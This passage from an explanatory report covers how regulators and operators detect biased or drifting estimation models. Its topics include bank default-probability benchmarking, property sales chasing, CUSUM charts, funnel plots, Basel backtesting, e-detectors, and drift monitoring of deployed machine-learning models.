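Because all the banks were rating the same borrower at the same time, differences in the mix of borrowers can't explain the deviations. The researchers concentrated on PDs because the other main estimate, the share of a loan lost after a default, can legitimately differ between banks, since some are better at recovering their money.

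The banks' average deviations ranged from 25% below the median to 69% above it. In absolute terms, they ranged from 0.32 percentage points below to 0.47 above. If the deviations were only noise, each bank's average would be close to zero. These averages understate how much the banks disagreed, because typically only two of them reported on a given loan. The median was then halfway between their estimates, so each bank's deviation was half of the disagreement.

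Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs. The usual measure of capital is the Tier 1 ratio, which is a bank's core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. When the Tier 1 ratio was one percentage point lower, the PD was about 0.07 points lower relative to the other banks. Across whole loan portfolios, the difference between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point. For a typical loan, lowering the PD from 1.5% to 0.8% cuts the required capital by about a sixth, because the risk-weighted amount falls from 90% of the loan to 75%. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), the journal version, reports the same link between low capital and low estimates.

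Plosser and Santos doubt that a sincere but more relaxed view of risk fully explains why banks with little capital report low PDs, because the link between capital and PDs also held within the same bank over time. It was stronger for large and risky loans, where a bank gains more from a low estimate, and for privately held borrowers, about whom outsiders know less. The PDs of low-capital banks also explained less of the interest they charged, which suggests that these banks left some of what they knew about their borrowers out of the reported estimates. This interest-rate evidence is weaker than the rest, because only eight banks had enough loans for the test.

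Plosser and Santos point out that a PD lower than other banks' is not necessarily inaccurate. To check, a researcher needs to know which borrowers defaulted. Behn and colleagues, whose work they cite, had this information for Germany. German banks gave lower PDs to loans whose capital requirement depended on the bank's own model than to loans under the standard rules, but the loans with the lower PDs defaulted more often.

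The European Banking Authority compares EU banks' models every year. EBA (2026) covers the 2025 exercise, which used data from the end of 2024. Supervisors answered questions about 87 banks and judged almost half of the estimates adequate. In several types of loan, they found 10–13% of the estimates unjustifiably low, while the share that was unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5%. This imbalance fits the banks' incentives. But EU law requires supervisors to act when a bank underestimates its capital needs, so they may also search harder for low estimates than for high ones.

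The EBA also tested how much of the variation reflects real differences in risk. It sorted banks into four groups by their average default rate over ten years. Banks with more defaults reported higher PDs on average, but the groups overlapped widely. For corporate loans, the amount lent relative to collateral explained only 15% of the variation in estimated losses after default. Banks also use different data periods, safety margins and calibration methods, which may explain some of the rest, so it is not necessarily error or manipulation. The EBA plans to study these differences over the next few years.

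Supervisors make limited use of the results. In 49% of responses, they said they had not used the comparison to identify new underestimates, often because they were already dealing with the problem by other means.

### Moving the benchmark

An operator or the people it measures can close the gap between estimates and a benchmark without making the estimates more accurate, by changing the benchmark or the cases compared. Property assessors call one version of this sales chasing, which the Indiana Administrative Code, in *"Sales chasing" defined*, describes as using the sale of a property to trigger a reappraisal at or near the selling price.

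Suppose a town has 1,000 houses, all assessed at 80% of their market value. Fifty of them sell, and the assessor raises those 50 to their sale prices. A ratio study that uses these sales finds a median ratio of 1.00 and a COD of zero, although the other 950 houses are still at 80%. A recent buyer pays 25% more tax than a neighbour with an identical house that did not sell. The assessor avoids the revaluation that the state might have ordered after a bad result.

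A COD of zero would arouse suspicion, and IAAO's draft treats any COD below the normal range as a warning sign. The draft raises the lower limit from 5 to 10 for most non-residential property, after criticism that 5 was unrealistically low (IAAO, 2026). But an assessor could avoid both problems for homes by setting the 50 values at random within 10% of the sale prices, which would give an acceptable COD of about 5.

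The draft describes several ways to catch this:

- Compare how much the assessments of sold and unsold houses changed, leaving out any that owners have rebuilt. If sold houses rose by 10% and unsold ones by 4%, and the difference is statistically significant, sales chasing is likely. In the invented town, the changes are 25% and zero.
- Repeat the study with houses that sold after the assessor could no longer change the values. In the town, the median would fall from 1.00 to 0.80.
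- Count how many ratios are within 2% of the average. Even in a very predictable market, with a standard deviation of 5%, only about a third of them should be that close. This test needs at least 30 sales.

Assessors can also use later sales to correct the problem, because a new ratio study based on them gives a valid result. In Indiana, 50 Ind. Admin. Code 27-11-2 requires assessors to consider at least one detection method and to redo the ratio study if they probably have a problem.

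An assessor can get the same false result unintentionally by using a statistical model that fits the sold houses too closely, so that it values them more accurately than the rest of the town. A tax office would make a similar mistake if it corrected its estimates for audited restaurants before calculating the average gap.

Comparisons with prior years invite a different response. If a good result this year means a higher target next year, people have a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Suppose the tax office pays its inspectors a bonus b for each euro of unpaid tax they recover above a target, and deducts the same amount for each euro below it. Each year it moves the target by a fraction λ of the difference between the result and the old target. An extra euro recovered this year earns b now, but it raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ),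 and so on. If the inspectors value a euro next year at d euros today, the extra euro is worth

b × (1 − d) / (1 − d + dλ)

With d = 0.95 and a target equal to last year's result (λ = 1), this is 5% of b. If b is 10 cents, the inspectors gain only half a cent from each extra euro they recover, and many will not think it worth the effort. Moving the target halfway towards the latest result each year (λ = 0.5) raises the value to just under 10% of b. If inspectors hold back, the office sees results in line with last year's and cannot tell that they could have recovered more.

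The calculation assumes that the inspectors expect to stay in the same district. Those who move to another district every year have no reason to hold back, because someone else inherits the target. The office could also fix the target for several years, but then it would gradually become outdated.

Restaurants would face a similar incentive if the office based five years of estimates on one audited year. At a tax rate of 10%, an extra 10,000 euros of turnover in that year would add 5,000 euros to the owner's later tax. The owner could then profit by closing for a few weeks of renovation during the audited year.

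Peers can also move a benchmark together. Suppose five banks correctly estimate a borrower's PD at 2%, and three of them then lower their estimates to 1.5%. The median falls to 1.5%, and the two accurate banks now seem to overestimate the risk by a third. The three banks don't need to coordinate for this to happen. Plosser and Santos warn that formal comparisons may lead banks to report what they expect other banks to report, instead of what they believe about the loan.

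EU banks' estimates of the probability that corporate loans will default have become more alike. The European Banking Authority (EBA) found that, among 40 banks with data for the whole period, the range containing nearly all the banks' average estimates narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The EBA suggests that regulators' efforts to standardise the models may be the reason. The range would also narrow if banks copied each other, so the trend doesn't show that the estimates have become more accurate.

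A comparison with actual defaults is more informative and mostly reassuring. On average, PDs were above the ten-year default rate for every type of loan EBA examined. However, the ten years to 2024 contain nothing like the financial crisis of 2008. Default rates have also risen since 2022 for most loans to households and small businesses, and in some cases PDs have risen less. Banks are supposed to base PDs on long-run averages, so some delay is normal. If the yearly default rate doubled from 1% to 2% and stayed there, a ten-year average would reach only 1.1% after the first year. Every bank using such an average would underestimate defaults at the same time, so comparing the banks with each other would not reveal the error.

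## Detecting a persistent gap when the true values are known

Each quarter's random audit gives the tax office an average gap with a standard error of about 2%. The office has to decide when a run of modest gaps justifies action. To judge the gaps against chance, it divides each one by the standard error:

z = average gap / 2%

If the model is right, z varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A gap of 3% gives z = 1.5.

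### Testing one quarter at a time

A simple rule is to act whenever z exceeds 2, which means a gap above 4%, but this often misses small lasting gaps. A gap of 2% costs the treasury about 2 million euros a year, yet it has a 16% chance of pushing z above 2 in any one quarter. Even when the model is correct, z exceeds 2 by chance about once in 44 quarters, so the office has a 37% chance of at least one false alarm in five years. Raising the limit to 2.58 reduces false alarms to one in 200 quarters, but the office then needs 17 quarters on average to find the 2% gap.

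The rule also does not use audits from earlier quarters. The office could instead pool all its audits and test the pooled average every quarter, but each new test is another chance of a false alarm. At the usual 5% level, a correct model has about a 25% chance of failing at least one of the first 20 tests, and it will eventually fail one if the tests continue for long enough.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this problem. They drew series of yes-or-no outcomes with a known rate of 60% and computed an ordinary lower confidence limit that should be wrong 10% of the time. It met that standard when they checked each series once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recomputed it as the data arrived, the share of series in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

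The usual remedy is to divide the permitted error among the tests, for example half for the first test, a quarter for the second and so on. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that with this division the margin of error stopped shrinking as data accumulated. A more gradual division worked better but was still less precise than the betting methods described below.

### The cumulative sum chart

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until together they amount to strong evidence. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial production. The office starts with S₀ = 0 and computes each quarter

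S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

It raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h. Suppose the office chooses k = 0.5 and h = 3.5, and the audits find gaps of 2, 3, 2, 3 and 3%.

| Quarter | Average gap | z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 3% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The alarm comes in the fifth quarter, although z never reached 2.

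The formula comes from comparing two explanations of the data. In one, the model is right and z has a mean of 0. In the other, a lasting gap has raised the mean to δ. For normally distributed z, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for one quarter is

δz − δ²/2 = δ(z − δ/2)

Adding up z − δ/2 therefore adds up the evidence for the gap, so k should be half the shift the office most wants to detect. A gap of 2% is one standard error, which gives δ = 1 and k = 0.5. The final value, S = 4.0, means the five results are e⁴, or about 55, times as likely with a 2% gap as with no gap.

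S cannot fall below zero because the office doesn't know when a gap might have begun. Without this floor, S would fall by an average of 0.5 a quarter while the model was right. After five years without a gap it would be around −10, and a new 2% gap would take about 20 quarters just to bring it back to zero. With the floor, S always measures the evidence from the starting date that makes the case for a gap strongest.

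The chart also gives a rough date and size for the drift. S was last at zero just before the first quarter, so the gap probably began around then. The average gap since that date is 2.6%, which is probably a slight overestimate because the office stops counting just after a high result.

### Run length and delay

The average run length is the average number of periods until an alarm. It should be long when the model is right and short when the model has drifted. If μ is the true mean of z, a standard approximation for a chart that starts at zero is

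average run length ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), where Δ = μ − k and b = h + 1.166

With no gap, Δ is −0.5 and b is 4.67, so the average time to a false alarm is about 200 quarters. With a 2% gap, Δ is +0.5 and the average time to detection is about 7 quarters. The next table compares this chart with a test of each quarter separately, at the same false alarm rate.

| True gap | Quarters to an alarm, limit of z = 2.58 | Quarters to an alarm, CUSUM |
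|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| 1% | 53 | 22 |
| 2% | 17 | 7 |
| 3% | 7 | 4 |
| 4% | 3.5 | 3 |
| 8% | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The CUSUM detects a 2% gap about ten quarters sooner than the single-quarter test, which saves about 5 million euros in tax. The single-quarter test is faster for a sudden gap of 8%, so an office can reasonably run both, as long as it counts the false alarms from both.

A higher limit makes false alarms much rarer and lengthens the delay only moderately. At h = 5, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 940 quarters and detects a 2% gap in 10 quarters instead of 7. At h = 2.5, it gives a false alarm once in 69 quarters and detects the gap in about 5. No run length is standard in the way that the 5% level is for ordinary tests, because the consequences of a false alarm vary so much between applications. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues,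 2025), a review of 94 studies, identifies alert fatigue as a recurring problem for engineers who monitor models and attributes it partly to badly chosen thresholds.

The office could also detect drift sooner by doing more audits. With 200 a quarter instead of 100, it would find a 2% gap in about 4.5 quarters, saving roughly 1.4 million euros each time such a gap appears. But the extra audits cost 800,000 euros a year, so they pay for themselves only if a new gap of this size appears at least every two years or so.

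A false alarm can come well before the average of 200 quarters, and the chance of one within five years is a little under 10%. The 200-quarter average also depends on the standard error being right. If wet summers and other temporary shocks raise the standard deviation of the quarterly average from 2% to 2.5%, false alarms come about every 60 quarters.

### Adjusting for the risk of each case

The restaurant chart allows for differences between restaurants because it compares each audited turnover with the model's estimate for that restaurant. On a chart of raw outcomes, a surgeon who takes on sicker patients may trigger an alarm because more of them die, even though the surgeon operates as well as before.

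Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, solved this by giving each patient a score that depends on the risk of death before the operation, p. For a chart that looks for a doubling of the odds of death, the scores are

- death: log(2 / (1 + p))
- survival: log(1 / (1 + p))

The chart adds these scores in place of z − k. If a patient with a 2.5% risk dies, the sum rises by 0.67, and if the patient survives, it falls by 0.02. For a patient with a risk of about 54%, a death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43. Steiner and colleagues cite a proof by Moustakides that no scheme with the same run length between false alarms detects the specified change faster than one that uses likelihood scores.

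They applied the chart to 6,994 heart operations at one UK centre from 1992 to 1998, using the first two years to estimate the risks. With a limit of 4.5, the chart would give a false alarm on average once every 9,600 patients or so, or roughly every nine years. An unadjusted chart made the trainee surgeons look much better than their colleagues. Only 2.5% of the trainees' patients died, compared with 6.6% overall, but the trainees did the more straightforward operations. If an operation ran into serious trouble, an experienced surgeon took over and the case counted as that surgeon's. A score based on the patient's condition before the operation can't correct for such transfers.

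An alarm on a risk-adjusted chart means that outcomes no longer match the estimates. The cause could be the surgeon or the risk model. An outdated model can also hide bad surgery. In 2011, a heart surgeon whose patients had twice the usual odds of dying would have lost about 5.4% of them, which is still below EuroSCORE's average estimate of 7.6%. For this reason, Steiner and colleagues run a second chart to detect improvements and re-estimate the risks when it gives an alarm. They also warn that some risk factors depend on the surgeon's judgement, so a surgeon who exaggerates them will appear to do better than predicted.

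### Comparing many peers at once

Suppose the country has 40 tax districts of different sizes, and the national office wants to know which of them have a badly calibrated model. Ranking them by average gap would put mostly small districts at both ends, because their averages vary most by chance. A funnel plot avoids this by plotting each district's average gap against its number of audits, n, with limits that depend on n:

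limits = 0 ± 2 × 20% / √n

The limits narrow from ±8% for 25 audits to ±4% for 100 and ±2% for 400, which gives the plot its funnel shape. The statistician David Spiegelhalter set out the method for hospitals and other institutions in 2005.

Even if all 40 models are right, about two districts will fall outside these limits by chance. Widening the limits to 3.1 standard errors reduces the expected number to less than 0.1, but the gap in a district with 100 audits must then exceed 6% to fall outside them.

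In practice, far more institutions fall outside the limits than chance would explain. Statisticians call this overdispersion. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from the UK's assessment of university research, attributes it to the inevitable limits of risk adjustment. Districts may differ, for example, in how many of their restaurants do home delivery, which the model ignores. One remedy is to add a variance τ² for such differences:

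limits = 0 ± 2 × √((20%)²/n + τ²)

Another method is to multiply all the original limits by the same factor. The table uses τ = 3% and a factor of 1.8, chosen so that both methods give the same limits at 100 audits.

| Audits | Chance only | Added variance | Multiplied limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±8% | ±10% | ±14.4% |
| 100 | ±4% | ±7.2% | ±7.2% |
| 400 | ±2% | ±6.3% | ±3.6% |

With the added variance, the limits never narrow below ±6%, however many audits a district has. A district with 400 audits and a gap of 5% is therefore inside these limits but outside the limits set without the added variance. Significance's *Stafford Hospital* reports that two ways of setting limits for the English hospital mortality index also differed considerably in how many hospital trusts they singled out. Adding the variance makes more sense if the districts really differ, because more audits cannot remove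 a real difference. However, both methods treat the existing spread as normal. If restaurants in a third of the districts are hiding seats, the spread grows, the limits widen and those districts may pass.

A funnel plot covers a fixed period, so it can also be slow to show a change. In *Debate*, Woodall and Steiner point out that adding up results over time before plotting them can delay detection. In their simulations, the risk-adjusted CUSUM performed much better than the variable life-adjusted display, a popular running chart of surgical outcomes.

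Running a CUSUM for each district brings back the problem of multiple comparisons. If each of 40 charts gives a false alarm once in 200 quarters, the national office gets one about every five quarters. To get only one in 200 quarters across the whole country, the office would have to raise h from 3.5 to about 7.1. The average delay in detecting a gap of one standard error would then double to about 15 quarters.

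### The Basel test of bank loss models

Bank supervisors use a much simpler test for models of trading losses. Each day, the bank's model estimates the value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. According to *Key requirements*, from the rulebook of Bahrain's central bank, the bank counts how many of the previous 250 business days were exceptions, meaning days when its loss was larger than the estimate. A correct model should average 2.5 exceptions.

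If exceptions are independent, the probability of exactly x of them is

P(x) = C(250, x) × 0.01^x × 0.99^(250−x)

where C(250, x) is the number of ways to choose x days out of 250. The Basel rules divide the results into three zones. The table gives the probability of each zone for a correct model and for one whose losses exceed the estimate on 2% of days.

| Zone | Exceptions | Correct model (1%) | Faulty model (2%) |
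|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% |

Under the rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a red result almost certainly indicates a problem, while an amber one is a reason to ask questions. More exceptions can also raise the multiplier in the bank's capital requirement. The table supports this caution about amber results, since a correct model has about a 68% chance of getting at least one in ten separate years. A green result doesn't show that a model is correct, because a model with twice the permitted number of exceptions has a 44% chance of getting one.

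These boundaries apply only to a sample of 250 days. For other sample sizes, *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, from the Saudi central bank's (SAMA) rulebook, requires new boundaries based on the binomial probabilities. According to *Backtesting exception KPI*, amber starts at the number of exceptions where the probability that a correct model produces that many or fewer reaches 95%, and red starts where it reaches 99.99%. With 100 days, amber would start at three exceptions and red at six.

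The count ignores the size and timing of the losses. Five exceptions in one week may indicate that the model reacts too slowly to a crisis, but they count the same as five spread over a year. The test is also one-sided, so a bank that always overestimates its losses will have no exceptions and stay in the green zone.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Calculating the run length of an ordinary CUSUM requires knowing how z behaves when the model is right. A newer family of tests gives guarantees under weaker assumptions, and operators can check the results as often as they like.

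These tests have an interpretation in terms of betting. Suppose someone starts with one euro and bets against the tax office's model every quarter. The bet multiplies the capital by

L_t = e^(z_t − 0.5)

If the model is right and z is normally distributed, the average value of L is 1, so the bet is fair. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the capital will ever reach 20 euros to at most 1 in 20. The office can therefore check the capital every quarter and raise an alarm as soon as it reaches 20 euros, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Statisticians call this kind of capital an e-process.

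In the example, the capital after each quarter is 1.6, 4.5, 7.4, 20.1 and 54.6 euros, so the alarm comes in the fourth quarter. But the bet works well only because the gap existed from the start. If the model had first been right for five years, the capital would typically have shrunk to about e⁻¹⁰ euros, and with a 2% gap it would then need around 26 quarters to reach 20 euros.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, deal with this by starting a new bet in every period. Each quarter, the office puts in another euro, and the total capital becomes

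M_t = L_t × (M_{t−1} + 1)

After n quarters the office has put in n euros. Because the bets are fair, the expected total when the office stops can't exceed the expected number of quarters played. If the office stops when M reaches 200, the average number of quarters played, which is the average run length, must therefore be at least 200, and no simulation is needed to show this.

If the office keeps only the best of these bets instead of adding them up, the result is again a CUSUM. With k = 0.5, the logarithm of the best bet rises and falls with S. But the office can use the same limit of 200 for this CUSUM without knowing how z is distributed before a change, as long as the bets are fair or unfavourable. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when both use the same limit, because its alarm never comes later than the CUSUM's.

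If the data are not normal, the office can use other bets. Some, for example, require only that the observations have known upper and lower limits and that their mean stays below a given level before the change, so the spread may vary from one period to the next. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes e-detectors as the first methods with a proven run length for many problems of this kind.

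Shin and colleagues tested the method on the points difference in every regular-season game the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team played from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no difference would exceed 80 points, and looked for a rise in the average from −1 or less to above 1. With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, more than ten seasons, the detector gave an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned to the team in 2014.

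### Tracking the losses of a deployed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply the same ideas to a deployed model's average loss, such as its error rate or squared error. Their test ignores changes in the data that do no harm. It works in three steps:

1. Before deployment, compute an upper confidence limit U for the average loss on data the model was not trained on.
2. During deployment, update a lower confidence limit L for the average loss whenever true values arrive. This limit must hold at all times simultaneously, like the limit on the betting capital.
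3. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U plus a tolerance, such as five percentage points of accuracy.

If the two limits have a combined error of 5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The test can use true values that arrive late, but it can't run without them.

In one experiment, a network trained on images of handwritten digits was given distorted versions. The test was meant to raise an alarm if the error rate rose by more than ten percentage points. Only shifting the digit within the image consistently caused an alarm, although to a person this is arguably the least harmful of the distortions tried. On photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest consistently caused an alarm. A different kind of betting test, which looks for any departure from a stable distribution, reacted similarly to slow harmful drift and slow harmless drift.

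The losses must have fixed upper and lower limits. One estimate could be ten times the true turnover, so a tax office would have to cap individual gaps, for example at ±100%.

When the data keep changing, the test uses the average loss since deployment. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests this kind of average. The average reacts slowly to late changes. If the model is right for 20 quarters and then develops a 4% gap, the average gap since deployment takes another 20 quarters to reach 2%. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that an operator can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every point in time. The operator then gives up the 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm and instead gets a guaranteed average run length, which is a minimum for the average time until a false alarm.

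### How much delay the guarantees cost

Shin and colleagues note that an ordinary CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay if the distributions before and after the change are both known. For the tax office, a CUSUM with a limit of h = 3.5 raises a false alarm about every 200 quarters on average and finds a 2% gap in 7. The guaranteed limit of 200 corresponds to h = log 200 = 5.3. If z is normal, this limit raises a false alarm about every 1,270 quarters and finds the gap in 11. The guarantee therefore delays detection by about four quarters, in which the office loses 2 million euros in tax.

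The sum of bets recovers part of this. In the worked example, M is 1.6, 7.2, 13.5, 39.5 and 110 after each of the first five quarters. Another 3% gap in the sixth quarter would raise M to 302 and trigger an alarm, one quarter later than the ordinary CUSUM. The CUSUM with the guaranteed limit would need a further 3% gap in the seventh quarter to trigger an alarm.

Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove that no method can do much better when false alarms have to be very rare. If γ is the required run length and I is the average evidence per period against the closest distribution that still counts as unchanged, the worst-case average delay is at least about

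log γ / I

They also construct a betting method that achieves this for data with fixed limits. For a 2% gap, I is 0.5, so with γ = 200 the formula gives 10.6 quarters. The ordinary CUSUM takes only 7 because the formula becomes accurate only for very long run lengths. The formula still shows that, for normal data, doubling the gap quadruples I and cuts the delay to about a quarter. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay is shorter when a model's loss increases more.

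Detection takes longer when the level before the change is unknown. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) presents a method that requires neither the old level nor the new one. Saha and Ramdas simulated a shift after 500 observations, with a guaranteed run length of 1,000, and compared their method with an earlier one that uses repeated confidence intervals. The last column uses the formula above to give the approximate delay of an ordinary CUSUM with the same run length when both levels are known.

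| Shift, in standard deviations | Saha and Ramdas | Earlier method | CUSUM, both levels known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17.3 | 28.5 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 5 |
| 2.0 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 3 |

The comparison with the CUSUM is somewhat unfair to the new method, whose actual run length may be well above the guaranteed 1,000.

A method that has to learn the old level may also never detect a change that comes early, because the new level soon looks normal. Saha and Ramdas prove an upper limit on the chance of detecting such a change. If the tax office tolerates a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a shift of one standard error begins after only two quarters, its chance of ever detecting the shift is at most 37%. The office avoids this problem with random audits, because it knows that a correct model has an average gap of zero. If it compared each year's estimates only with those of earlier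 years, it would have to learn the normal level from the data and could miss a model that was wrong almost from the start.

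## Detecting drift when the true values are late, missing or altered

The alarms described so far need a steady supply of true values, and many operators don't have one. In card fraud, the true values arrive days or weeks later, when customers dispute payments. Insurance claims can take months or years, and some clinical outcomes take years, as Solozobov points out in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026).

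Such a delay adds to the time an operator needs to detect drift. The tax office's cumulative chart detects a 2% gap after about seven quarters. If inspectors take a year to complete each audit, detection takes about eleven, and the extra four quarters cost the treasury 2 million euros.

### Watching the inputs

An operator knows the inputs at once, so many operators check whether new inputs look like old ones. In finance, the most common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The operator sorts the cases into bins and computes

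PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of old cases in bin i and qᵢ is the share of new ones. The PSI is zero if the shares are identical, and many firms treat a value above 0.2 as a significant change.

Suppose the tax office compares the first 100 registration forms of the year with its register of 2,000 restaurants.

| Seats | Register | New forms | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
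| Under 30 | 30% | 50% | 0.10 |
| 30 to 70 | 50% | 40% | 0.02 |
| Over 70 | 20% | 10% | 0.07 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.19 |

The PSI stays just below the limit, although the share of small restaurants has risen from 30% to 50%.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test uses cumulative shares instead of bins. For every number of seats, it compares the share of restaurants with that many seats or fewer in the old and new data, and takes the largest difference. Here the largest difference is at least 20 percentage points, because 50% of the new restaurants have under 30 seats, compared with 30% of the old ones. If nothing had changed, a difference above 14 points would occur in only about 5% of samples of this size, so the KS test raises an alarm.

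The KS test and the PSI react differently to sample size. With 2,000 new forms, the limit for the KS test would be about 4 points, and the test would flag even a small, harmless shift. The PSI's limit of 0.2 is the same for any number of cases, so in small samples chance alone can push the index over it. If nothing has changed, the average PSI is roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of new cases. With 10 bins and 50 new cases, that average is 0.18, just below the limit.

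Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often such false alarms occur, using about 30,000 census records with 14 inputs such as age. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh compared a random batch of these records with the full set, so every alarm was false. The table gives the number of days with an alarm, averaged over five runs.

| Cases per day | Days with a false alarm, PSI | Days with a false alarm, KS test |
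|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Ordinary sampling noise explains the alarms at 50 cases, but not the 29 alarms at 100 cases, where the average PSI should be only 0.09. Rare categories may explain those. A category that contains 2% of the old cases has a 13% chance of being absent from a batch of 100. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so software often substitutes a tiny share such as 0.01%, which makes one empty category add about 0.1 to the PSI.

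The KS results look too good, because fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would produce a false alarm on about half of all days. Singh concludes that a correction for multiple testing greatly reduces false alarms, but the figures are identical with and without it. The software may have applied the correction in both cases.

A detector can also have a low rate of false alarms because it rarely detects anything. Maximum mean discrepancy, a detector in the study that compares all the inputs jointly, gave almost no false alarms, but it missed nearly every change when Singh shifted people's ages by 5 to 20 years. The KS test detected the largest shifts on up to 90% of days.

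### Input changes and errors

An operator can't tell from an alarm about the inputs, even a correct one, whether the estimates have become less accurate. Leest and colleagues give the example of an online shop that suddenly gets fewer visits from younger users. The alarm would look the same whether a marketing campaign for older shoppers had temporarily skewed the traffic, a competitor's sale had changed how young customers behave, or a software fault had corrupted the data. In the first case the shop can wait, but in the second it needs to retrain the model.

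Errors can also grow while the inputs stay the same. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) demonstrates this using a survey of mental health among technology workers and a model that predicts whether a person has sought treatment. The paper describes a simulator that reproduced the relations in the survey. Over 20 steps, the simulator weakened the link between people reporting that their mental health interfered with their work and having sought treatment, while leaving the distribution of every input unchanged.

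The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the three most important inputs never reached significance, and neither did a check on the inputs' joint pattern. A third monitor, which measured the largest change in any of the 22 inputs, gave an alert at 14 of the 21 points checked. No input had really changed, so all 14 alerts were due to chance, including one at step 4, when precision was at its highest.

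Lafrance and colleagues also tested a detector that uses true outcomes and raises an alarm when precision drops by more than five percentage points. The first alarm came at step 6 when outcomes were immediate and at step 10 when they were a week late. There was no alarm when they were a month or a year late, largely because the simulation covered only about 33 days. In a longer simulation, the detector with a month's delay would have received step 6's outcomes at step 24, or about day 40.

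### Estimating performance without outcomes

Some methods try to estimate a model's accuracy from its own probabilities. The best known is confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE). Suppose the tax office has a second model that estimates the probability that a restaurant is hiding seats, and it sends an inspector wherever this exceeds 50%. This month, the model flags four restaurants with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. If these are calibrated, inspectors should find hidden seats in 75% of such restaurants on average. If next month's probabilities are 70%, 65%, 60% and 55%, the office can calculate before any inspections that the expected share has fallen to 62.5%.

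CBPE therefore works when the mix of cases changes but fails when the relation between inputs and outcome changes, because that change breaks the calibration it relies on. If honest owners start to fit the pattern that used to indicate hidden seats, the inspectors may be right only half the time while CBPE still estimates 75%. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) lists calibrated probabilities and an unchanged relation as the method's two main assumptions, and reports that its accuracy fell on data where the relation had changed. According to Solozobov, the error usually makes the model look better than it is.

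The same approach could not detect whether the tax office's turnover model was too high or too low on average. It would treat each estimate as the expected turnover, so the average gap would be zero by construction.

Where the relation is fairly stable, CBPE still does better than monitoring the inputs. *I ran 580 model-dataset experiments* (2024), a post on Hugging Face, compared the two approaches on US census data. It used several measures of input change to predict each model's area under the curve. CBPE and a related method came closest to the actual values. The predictions from input changes were slightly less accurate than assuming that the model performed as well as it had in its original test.

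A different approach compares several models. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a monitor called D3M, which works in three steps:

1. Train a neural network so that its last layer is a probability distribution instead of a fixed set of weights. Each draw from this distribution gives a slightly different model that should still fit the training data.
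2. Draw many such variants and apply them to old cases that were not used in training. Record how often the variant that disagrees most with the main model does so. Repeat this on many samples to learn the normal range.
3. Do the same with new cases, and raise an alarm if the disagreement is above, say, the 90th percentile of the normal range.

The variants should agree on familiar cases, where the training data leave little room for different answers, and diverge on unfamiliar ones. After the first two steps, the operator no longer needs the training data, which helps hospitals that may not keep patient records on every device.

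Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on data where they knew the model had become less accurate. They allowed false alarms in 10% of cases. The table compares its detection rate with that of Detectron, an earlier method that also uses disagreement but needs the training data and must retrain models during monitoring.

| New data | D3M, 10 cases | Detectron, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
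|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 38% | 24% | 69% | 82% |
| A new collection of photographs | 40% | 37% | 74% | 83% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 97% | 99% | 96% |

D3M's detection rate on the heart patients was erratic, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs when it had 50 cases. D3M did better on hospital records. A model trained on admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days stayed about as accurate in later years, and D3M gave few false alarms. When the researchers trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older patients, its accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

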